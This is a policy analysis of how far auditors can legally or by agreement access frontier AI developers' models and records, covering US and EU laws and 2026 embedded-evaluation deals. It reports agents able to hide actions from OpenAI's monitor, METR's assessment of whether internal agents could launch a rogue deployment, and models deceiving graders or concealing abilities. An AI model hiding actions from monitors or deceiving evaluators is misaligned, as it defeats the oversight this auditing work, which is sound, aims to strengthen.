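California enacted two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. They cover who may conduct audits and how, but do little to help auditors gain access to developers.

SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organisations", which assess the risks of AI systems. By 1 January 2028, the Government Operations Agency must set the requirements for designation. According to the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), applicants must submit the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods they propose to use. Auditors therefore propose their own methods, and the state can consider these when deciding whether to designate them. The agency must also consider whether an applicant reaches its conclusions free from the assessed company's control.

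However, the law expressly does not require developers to hire a designated organisation or undergo an audit, and it gives the organisation no right of access if they do. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. Developers have one incentive to take part, because in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. A developer that wants this benefit has a reason to let the auditor meet the standard.

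AB 1405 imposes mandatory rules on auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit covered by the law must be on a state register. The official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes rules on independence, protection for whistleblowers and a signed statement in each report that the audit followed the law. The agency can investigate auditors and remove them from the register. The digest mentions no duty on developers to open their records or models. A registered auditor may therefore be fully accountable for its own conduct but lack the access it needs to check a developer's claim.

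### The FRONTIER Act bill

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would give private auditors much stronger rights. It proposes an annual compliance audit for large developers and a separate, continuing assessment for very large ones.

The annual audit closely resembles the one in Illinois, with some nearly identical wording. It would apply to a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over the preceding three years. A start-up that had earned $100 million and spent $2 billion in that time would be covered, although its revenue would be below the Illinois threshold. But the auditor would check only whether the developer had followed its own framework, and not its other statements about risk.

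The bill's access clause is broader than the Illinois one. The auditor would get timely access to "all materials, records, personnel, systems, and all other information reasonably necessary" for its work. Access to personnel would let the auditor interview staff. Access to systems makes it much easier to argue for tests, because that right would mean little if the auditor could only look at a system. The comparison slightly strengthens the narrow reading of "materials" in the Illinois law, though an Illinois court would not have to infer anything from the wording of a federal bill.

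The continuing assessment would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. An independent verification organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce would judge whether the developer's framework, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, which a compliance audit does not assess. It would report at least every six months to the department's Under Secretary for AI Security and to the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the report first.

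These organisations would also propose their own methods. Each licence applicant would submit a plan listing its benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods, and saying how it would keep them up to date. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate, and would have to revoke it if new technology made the methods obsolete. Developers would have no formal role in approving the plan, but each could choose an organisation whose licensed methods it preferred.

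The organisation would also have its own reason to press for evidence. It could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy. That risk matters more because the bill would protect the organisation from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

For these organisations, the developer's security rules would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. The assessment report would have to describe any material limit on scope, access or information. Neither requirement appears in the bill's rules for the annual audit or in the Illinois Act. The bill does not define "reasonably necessary" in either part or mention particular forms of access, such as access to the weights or to a version of the model without refusals.

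A developer that wrongly denied access would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, and every day would count as a new violation. Thirty days of refusal could therefore cost up to $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. The verification organisation could refer the matter to the federal Attorney General, who could ask a court to order compliance, as could state attorneys general who had chosen to take part. The court would then decide what was reasonably necessary, at the request of a public official rather than the auditor.

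The government would also have powers that Illinois has not given its officials. The Under Secretary and the Attorney General could see the unredacted assessment and its supporting material on request. The Under Secretary could also order a new assessment at any time, without first showing that the earlier one was wrong, to reproduce earlier findings, check whether the developer had fixed a problem or examine a significant change in risk.

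All of this remains a proposal. The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor, hoped for a hearing in November. By 1 December his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was reworking the bill and might advance it without him, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would override only less strict state laws and would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

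If a federal law sets audit and reporting requirements at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's, the state's emergency management agency can designate that law, and a developer may then comply with it instead of the state law.

### The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, gives the European Commission direct powers over developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and include the models behind chatbots. Some of these powers apply only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold.

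Under Article 91, the Commission may ask a developer for the documentation the Act requires it to keep, and for any other information the Commission needs to assess the developer's compliance. The Commission doesn't have to suspect a violation. Its request must state the legal basis, the purpose, the information it wants, the deadline and the possible fines. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer beforehand. A panel of independent scientists that advises the office can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work.

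Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself to assess the developer's compliance, if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. The office may also evaluate the model to investigate systemic risks across the Union, in particular after a formal alert from the scientific panel. It does not have to exhaust its requests for documents before investigating systemic risks, which is sensible because the developer's documents may contain nothing about a danger the developer never looked for.

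To evaluate a model, the Commission may request access through an API, an interface that lets software query the model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention weights or internal activations, but "further appropriate technical means" is probably broad enough to include them. The Commission must give reasons for the request. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, so an outside evaluator could get legally backed access to a model, but only for that evaluation and as the Commission's agent.

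These powers of inquiry and evaluation have applied since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply. The Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access or supplying incorrect or misleading information. The Commission initially decides what it needs, and the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Because the powers are so new, the courts have had little opportunity to clarify when information counts as insufficient.

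Article 92 suits claims about what a model can do. To check a claim about what agents did, the Commission would need the transcripts and monitoring records, which it would have to request under Article 91.

### Source code and the trained model in high-risk systems

A separate part of the European Act covers "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for listed purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification, and certain safety components of products that already need approval under EU law. A company might build a high-risk hiring tool from a general-purpose model, though the model by itself is not a high-risk system.

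National market surveillance authorities, which police product safety, enforce these rules. They are entitled to full access to a high-risk system's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, as far as their tasks require. Article 74(13) sets stricter conditions for source code. An authority must make a reasoned request, the code must be necessary to assess whether the system complies with the rules, and the authority must have exhausted tests and checks based on the developer's data and documents, or found them insufficient.

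Source code is an odd last step in this sequence, because a modern model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, which are not in the code. An authority could receive all the code and still be unable to tell whether the model was hiding an ability, so this clause may not be worth fighting over.

Annex VII of the Act does reach the trained model. It describes how a "notified body", an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products before sale, examines certain high-risk systems. Many notified bodies are private companies that charge the developer a fee, but they exercise an official function and can refuse a certificate that the developer needs. Their powers increase in steps:

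1. The notified body examines the technical documentation and, where relevant to its task, has full access to the training, validation and testing data.
2. It may require the developer to supply further evidence or carry out further tests.
3. If the developer's tests do not satisfy it, the notified body must carry out adequate tests itself, as appropriate.
4. If all other reasonable means of checking conformity have proved insufficient, it can make a reasoned request for access to the training and trained models, including the relevant parameters.

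This is the most explicit rule in any of these laws on whether a developer can rely on its own tests. The developer can begin with them, but the notified body decides whether they are good enough and can ask for another test without showing that a result is false.

Examining the trained model last suits a system with a narrow purpose and good test data. It would work less well for checking a claim that a frontier model lacks a dangerous ability, because the earlier steps could miss an ability that the model conceals or refuses to show.

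Among the purposes the Act lists, Annex VII matters mainly for biometric systems, and even their developers can usually assess themselves if they fully apply recognised technical standards. Developers of hiring and credit-scoring systems assess themselves whether or not they apply such standards. For AI in regulated products, the assessor under the existing product law gets many of Annex VII's testing and access powers. The Act requires an appeal procedure against notified bodies' decisions.

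None of this will have much practical effect for some time, because an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### What the Code of Practice expects

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model does not need a certificate from a notified body. If the model has systemic risk, the Act requires the developer to evaluate it, including with adversarial tests, but does not give any private evaluator a right to take part. By contrast, the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to give private auditors access to their data and premises.

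The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, partly fills this gap. Signing it is voluntary, and developers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter calls on signatories to have qualified independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. A developer may go without external evaluators if the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched early and properly but found no one qualified.

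The Code describes access in more detail than any of the statutes. It gives 20 business days as a guide for testing most risks with most methods. Evaluation teams should also, where appropriate, be able to use a version of the model with the fewest safeguards and see its chain of thought, log-probabilities, activations and gradients. Charnock and colleagues recommend similar access for their upper levels. The Code also expects developers to give some independent evaluators free access after release, to help find risks that earlier tests missed.

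Words such as "adequate" and "as appropriate" leave the first judgement to the developer. An evaluator that gets only a public chatbot and a week to test it has no claim of its own under the Code, because the developer's promise is in effect made to the regulator. The evaluator can complain to the AI Office, which may consider the shortfall when it assesses the developer's compliance and may use Articles 91 and 92 to find out more.

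### Who may demand what

The table separates private auditors from public authorities. Notified bodies have their own category because many are private companies with an official function. "Without cause" means the person asking need not identify a fault in the developer's evidence, though the request must still be relevant to the task.

| Who may demand | Without cause | Only after a stated insufficiency | Who decides a dispute |
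|---|---|---|---|
| **Private:** Illinois auditor, from 2028 | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents | No separate step | Nobody named; a court, if the Attorney General sues over the audit |
| **Private:** California verification organisation | Nothing by statute; access depends on contract | Nothing by statute | Whoever the contract names, or a court |
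| **Private:** annual auditor under the FRONTIER Act bill | Materials, records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit | No separate step | A court, if a federal or participating state attorney general sues |
| **Private:** licensed verification organisation under the bill | The same kinds of access, for continuing assessment | No separate step | A court, as above; the organisation can refer the case |
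| **Private:** external evaluator under the EU Code | Nothing it can enforce; signatories promise adequate access | Nothing it can enforce | The developer at first; the AI Office may review compliance |
| **Official function:** EU notified body | Documentation and relevant data; further evidence or tests | Its own tests if the developer's are unsatisfactory; the trained model after other reasonable means fail | The notified body, subject to appeal |
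| **Public:** Illinois agency and Attorney General | Redacted audit report, risk summaries and incident reports | No further access specified | A court, if the Attorney General sues |
| **Public:** US Under Secretary under the bill | Unredacted assessments and supporting material; a new assessment for specified purposes | No separate step | The Under Secretary for redactions; a court for penalties and orders |
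| **Public:** European Commission | Documentation and information needed to assess compliance; model evaluation to investigate systemic risk | Model evaluation to assess compliance, if the information is insufficient | The Commission, subject to the Court of Justice |
| **Public:** EU national market surveillance authority | Documentation and data sets of high-risk systems | Source code, if necessary and if other checks are exhausted or insufficient | The authority, subject to national courts |

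## What developers agreed to give evaluators in 2026

None of the private auditors in that table could legally compel a frontier developer to open its models or records in 2026, so they saw only what a company agreed to show them. During the year, these agreements expanded from allowing a month's work with a few internal models to giving teams desks and laptops inside the developer's offices. They also came to differ widely in who decided what the auditor would examine.

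### Four companies and one report

Since 2023, METR had mostly tested one model at a time, beginning with GPT-4 and an early Claude. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assessed whole companies. From 16 February to 16 March, METR examined whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without any human's knowledge or permission.

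Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its models were improving. METR also used its own tests, the companies' published documentation, and results from a separate exercise in attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring.

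METR sorted this evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. METR could test the means directly because it had access to the models. But to judge the opportunity, it had to know how well each company's monitors worked, and for that it relied largely on what the companies told it, except at Anthropic.

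The companies could decide which of their non-public facts METR disclosed, but they could not veto the report. They could also leave the exercise silently at any point before approving the release of their information, an option METR offered partly because it depends on good relations with developers. More companies than the four named in the report may therefore have started, and one with something alarming to hide could easily have left. METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026.

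### Two investigations inside OpenAI

Auditors went on site at OpenAI twice that summer. For the six-day investigation of the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI first invited three researchers for two days, then asked them back twice. Mother Jones reports that two of them came from METR and one from another safety non-profit.

The three evaluators had too many records to read themselves, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents. At one minute per transcript and eight hours a day, three people can read 8,640 transcripts in six days. They said the agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident, or missed key details.

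This affects some findings more than others. A researcher can check an AI agent's report that a message exists by opening the message, but can't check its report that it found nothing else of interest without reading the rest. So the investigation could establish specific things that OpenAI's agents did more firmly than it could establish that they did nothing more. Without access to the main model, the researchers also had little means of testing why the agents acted as they did. Greenblatt added that researchers lack good ways to understand what many agents are doing when they work together, and extra days on site would not have solved that.

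A study of one breach also could not show how common such behaviour was. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI and alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An auditor would need records from well beyond a single incident to assess that allegation.

The other exercise ran from 21 July to 11 August and tested the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. METR and Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, each sent one researcher. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. But they had escorts on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the premises.

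METR and Redwood found, among other things, a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. A customer testing the public product would have had little chance of finding it. OpenAI told them that it had since patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they published their summary in October. Their assessment covered the system only up to 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it. Short visits are poorly suited to checking fixes, because the developer may finish the fixes after the auditor has left.

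### The September pledges and the White House Accord

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. The first step in his plan was to let independent evaluators work inside AI companies. NPR reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised evaluators "employee-like access" to his company's internal systems.

What evaluators get from a promise of employee-level access depends on which employee the company has in mind. Someone studying safety at an AI company can typically search the code, follow discussions between colleagues, ask an engineer what a strange result means, and run a new experiment the same afternoon. But employees in different jobs don't all see the same things.

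In a public letter of 18 September, more than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, wrote that AI companies should not own or govern evaluators or do other significant business with them, and that payment should never depend on the findings. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight.

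On 29 September, six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). OpenAI describes its commitment under the Accord as "independent assessments of our safety controls". A company could arguably meet that commitment by letting an auditor read its safety documents and test a few filters, without letting the auditor search its code or talk freely to its staff.

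In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI's announcement of its assessments in November mentioned the Accord but not Altman's pledge. He reads this as OpenAI retreating to the weaker commitment, though he hopes he is wrong. An omission from a blog post is weak evidence, and the terms OpenAI agreed to are a better guide.

### Anthropic's agreements with Accenture and METR

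On 18 September, Anthropic announced its first embedded assessment, in which outside staff work inside the developer on its systems. The consulting company Accenture would lead it through Faculty, its specialist AI business. The work includes alignment assessments, tests of safeguards and red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave (CNA, *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation*).

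Anthropic promised Accenture access "comparable to an employee's". ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that this includes observing models during training, following decisions about how Anthropic builds and deploys them, and speaking directly to employees. Accenture could therefore check claims about Anthropic's procedures as well as claims about its models. But Anthropic said the exact details were "still being worked out", so in September there was no way to tell what would happen if Anthropic refused Accenture's request for a record.

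Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly, but said pooled or government money should replace this in the long term. A fee that doesn't depend on the findings would satisfy the researchers' condition on payment, but an auditor could still be more cautious if a large contract is due for renewal. Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers, which would make it less dependent on Anthropic.

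The agreement with METR followed on 15 October and was more specific. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access to internal tools and systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic described this access as broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Those teams are a better benchmark than "an employee" because they do much the same job as METR.

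Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* gives the fullest account of the exceptions. METR does not see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or model architecture. Anthropic fears that architectural details could leak, since METR's staff may also work with its competitors, but says it will generally try to share them, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. METR keeps the team's work from its other researchers, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on separate projects.

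Anthropic compares this arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider could. It concedes that the parallel is imperfect. The most important difference is that bank examiners have legal authority, while METR works at Anthropic by invitation.

Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have questioned METR's independence, citing its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and Anthropic expected METR to fund its own participation. METR's terms don't automatically apply to Accenture. Clubic describes a separate system of three access levels for Anthropic's other partners, including Accenture and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

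METR's 5 November report on Anthropic came from an older project. Anthropic had given METR internal data over about 11 weeks, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and let it interview researchers. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Outsiders could not have made the same estimate from released models alone, because those lag behind the ones the company is using.

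However, readers of the report did not get the same access. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that his company's many redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and sets out protocols for matters such as scoping and iteration, on-site security and discussions with employees. Under its general rule, assessors receive access "based on what each evaluation needs" to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". These resources include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the engineers responsible.

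The rule sensibly ties access to the question under study, but this means the choice of question determines what access the auditor gets. Once the two sides agree on a narrow question, the developer can truthfully say the auditor needs nothing else. Each of the four organisations has a different question and different terms.

Apollo Research has the widest agreement. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether training gives models an incentive for subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

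Apollo can query intermediate checkpoints and see relevant code, datasets and the results of reinforcement learning runs, including the available reasoning and rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. This access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons, exceptions that Mother Jones criticised. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* also lists an exception for material that is technically infeasible to share. OpenAI cannot withhold material merely because it is unfavourable.

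METR's assignment at OpenAI is much narrower, but METR has more freedom within it. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample the run's checkpoints, training and test rollouts, and monitor records. Within agreed limits on access, resources and safety, METR would "independently set assessment priorities and iterate on searches, analyses, and elicitation experiments".

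The last phrase is valuable because an early result often changes what is worth testing next. If METR finds ten rollouts in which the model deceived its grader, it can search for similar cases and then try to reproduce them on a checkpoint, without agreeing each new test with OpenAI. It needs OpenAI's agreement to look for the same behaviour in another training run or in internal use. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on a second test of OpenAI's monitors.

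Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest terms for changing the scope. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in a task). Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, and read their raw chains of thought. They can also read selected tests, many transcripts from earlier runs, and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe).

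Transluce can ask for more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It can run some of its own tools and tests on the available models. It accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer), will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and it doesn't fit Brundage and colleagues' definition of an audit unless Goodfire also checks a claim. Still, of the four announced tasks, this one most clearly requires access to a model's internals. If it goes well, future auditors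 could use it to argue that a developer can allow white-box work safely.

### The terms compared

The first table shows how long each team works and what it can see. "Not announced" means neither the parties nor the press had reported a figure.

| Arrangement | Length and team | Models and records |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | End date not announced; six people | Tools and systems comparable to those of Anthropic's risk teams, except customer data, legal advice and model architecture |
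| Anthropic and Accenture | Five-year investment plan; team size not announced | Access "comparable to an employee's", including models in training; details unsettled in September |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Four months; six people | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and code, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
| OpenAI and METR | Length and team size not announced | Checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records from one large training run |
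| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks; team size not announced | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, many past transcripts, safety cases |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Length and team size not announced | Internal models and training runs, with analysis of model internals |

The second table shows who controls the work.

| Arrangement | Who sets the scope, and how it can widen | Interviews | Own searches and experiments |
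|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Broad remit over risks, incidents and safety practices; architecture on internal approval | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Probably, given the risk teams' tools |
| Anthropic and Accenture | Broad remit announced; no rule for widening it reported | Direct conversations with employees | Red-teaming, alignment and safeguard tests |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI may withhold material on stated grounds | Staff OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others | Independent testing on the models provided |
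| OpenAI and METR | OpenAI and METR agree the limits; METR sets priorities within them | No specific terms reported | Yes, within the chosen run |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Agreed subject; Transluce requests more and OpenAI decides | Researchers OpenAI has approved, according to Mother Jones | Some of its own tools and tests |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Works with OpenAI's researchers | Its own interpretability platform |

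The two companies' agreements differ most clearly in how they treat material they don't mention. Anthropic's agreement with METR lists a few categories that METR can't see and gives it access to the rest, at least to the extent that Anthropic's own risk teams have access, whereas OpenAI's agreements list what the assessors can see. METR can presumably open an unfamiliar dataset it comes across at Anthropic unless the dataset falls into an excluded category. Transluce would have to find out that such a dataset exists at OpenAI and then ask for it.

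This comparison is between announced terms, and Anthropic's broader ones are still unproven. Evaluators can end up with less access than the terms suggest if staff are busy or managers interpret an off-limits category broadly. OpenAI's narrower terms have the advantage of showing readers fairly precisely what Transluce was entitled to and what it would have had to request.

At the hypothetical developer with 10 million transcripts, a team with METR's Anthropic terms could probably draw its own random sample of the transcripts that the monitor did not flag, unless they contained customer data. METR's OpenAI terms would let the team sample rollouts from one training run, but not transcripts of agents doing the company's everyday work. Apollo's first-stage access includes "flagged behaviors", which the team could use to judge whether the developer classified those cases correctly, but not to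 learn about the cases the monitor missed.

### Interviews and internal messages

Critics of OpenAI's programme focused on its rules on assessors' contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only to people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

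That rule probably does more damage than the approved list. OpenAI says assessors may ask for more names, so they can work around a limited list. But employees who want to report that a monitor failed, or that a manager ignored a result, now have to accept that the company will know about the conversation, and some will stay silent. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in preventing casual disclosure of trade secrets, but it could use confidentiality terms for that and let the first conversation happen in private.

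Von Arx also objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. This matters little for claims about what a model can do, because an auditor can test the model, but it matters more for claims about procedure. For example, release documents might show that a manager approved a test result, while messages from that week might show that the engineers doubted it. Auditors can also use messages to work out which records to request. But the messages contain a great deal of personal and commercial information unrelated to safety, so even a willing developer might prefer to answer targeted requests.

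### Whether standards exist

OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time". Its agreement with Transluce gives some support to that expectation. The two intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, using broader and deeper access, but have not finalised the details.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, says it meets the requirement for sufficient access by assessing models as close as possible to the version the developer will deploy and by requesting versions without safety filters or safety training. These conditions are useful for testing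 a model before release, but they don't settle whether an embedded auditor should read internal messages or choose its own interviewees.

OpenAI's terms fell short of the "employee-like access" that Altman himself chose as the benchmark, and a lack of detailed standards doesn't explain why. Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to that benchmark. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI deserves credit for bringing in capable auditors when nobody was forcing it to, but that the programme does not meet the September pledge. The published terms support him on the pledge. How voluntary the programme was is less clear, given the Accord and the political pressure after the summer's incidents.

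In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Apollo had already said that the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result.

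This matters less if Meinke was describing only the pilot's first stage. Evidence from one part of one model's training could support a limited conclusion about what that part rewarded, but not the claim that OpenAI's models have never attempted subversion during internal use, which covers other models and behavior outside training. If the pilot's scope stays that narrow, Apollo would have to leave that claim unassessed.

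## How far the developer may choose its own methods

Apollo complained about scope, meaning which part of OpenAI's work it could examine. Once the scope is agreed, there are still two methods to choose. The developer needs a way to produce its evidence, such as a monitor to run over its transcripts or a test of what a model knows about pathogens, and the auditor needs a way to test that evidence.

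Arguments about whether developers may "choose their own methods" often treat these choices as one. A developer may be right that outsiders shouldn't force it to change monitors, but still have no good reason to choose the transcripts the auditor uses to check its monitor. Suppose the auditor of the 10 million transcripts thinks a newer monitor would catch more misconduct. The auditor could ask the developer to switch, run the newer monitor itself on a sample, or report that the old one looks weak. Only the request to switch interferes with how the developer produces its evidence.

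### The case for deferring to the developer

Deference here means accepting the developer's way of producing evidence unless there is a specific reason not to. The usual argument for it is that the developer knows its systems best and bears the cost and the security risk, that no testing method is settled, and that developers can train their models to pass any test a rule prescribes.

The developer's knowledge is a real advantage, as Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) stresses. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, warns that the same model can perform quite differently depending on who runs it and how. It advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large difference. OpenAI asks outside evaluators of its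 models' abilities to run at least one baseline test through Codex, its own software for coding agents. This is a sensible use of the developer's knowledge because it sets a minimum and leaves the evaluator free to do more.

But people can know a system well without knowing its faults. METR and Redwood needed only about three weeks to find a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitor. Reuters reported that the researchers in the Hugging Face investigation received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI presumably knew its archive much better than they did. The gaps may have been innocent, but they show why an auditor should use the developer's expertise without taking its word that the evidence is complete.

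The premise about cost and security is also largely true. Repeating a full set of tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and a leak could help a competitor. Reuters reports that developers and evaluators discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. But if a poor method misses a danger, the public suffers too, so a company that considers only its own interests will probably stop testing too early. Security concerns can justify controls on where an auditor works and what it copies, but they seldom justify letting the developer pick the sample. Having employees watch the auditor also has a drawback, because they learn which tests it uses.

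The Frontier Model Forum notes that frontier capability tests have no common technical standard. The international network's guide covers automated tests of what models can do, but leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of agents and measurements of a model's tendencies. Any single method that a legislature required for all of these in 2026 would probably be a bad one.

However, the lack of a settled method weakens the developer's position too. If nobody knows how well a test works, a clean result from it deserves less confidence, whoever chose it. Some good practices are also settled enough that a rule could require them for almost any automated test, without specifying which test to use. These practices appear in the international network's advice to evaluators, which is to tune a test on different questions from those used for the final score, record every change they make, and compare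 automated grading with human judgement on a representative sample.

The last premise is that a prescribed method stops working once developers train against it. If a law named a set of questions, a developer could train its model on similar ones until it passed, and the questions could also end up in the training data by accident. This is a good reason not to write a test into law. If auditors' filings become public, it could also be a problem for laws like California's SB 813, under which auditors submit their methods to the state. But it is a stronger reason not to rely on the developer's own tests, since the developer can run those as often as it likes while training the model. The natural remedy is for the auditor to keep some of its tests private and change them from time to time.

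Together, the premises provide a fairly good reason to leave the developer in charge of producing its own evidence, but almost none to let it decide how the auditor tests that evidence.

### The case against

Even the narrower kind of deference has dangers. The simplest is that a developer runs several tests and reports the ones it likes. Suppose a model has a dangerous ability, and the developer has five tests that each have a 60% chance of exposing it. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one test comes back clean is:

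1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92

Suppose a developer runs five independent tests on a dangerous model, and each has a 40% chance of missing the danger. If the developer can report whichever test it prefers, it will have a clean one to show about 92% of the time. All five will come back clean only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). Real tests tend to share weaknesses, so the difference would be smaller in practice, but a reader still needs to know how many tests the developer ran. One remedy is preregistration, which means settling and recording the plan before collecting any data. The international network describes this as best practice for AI evaluations.

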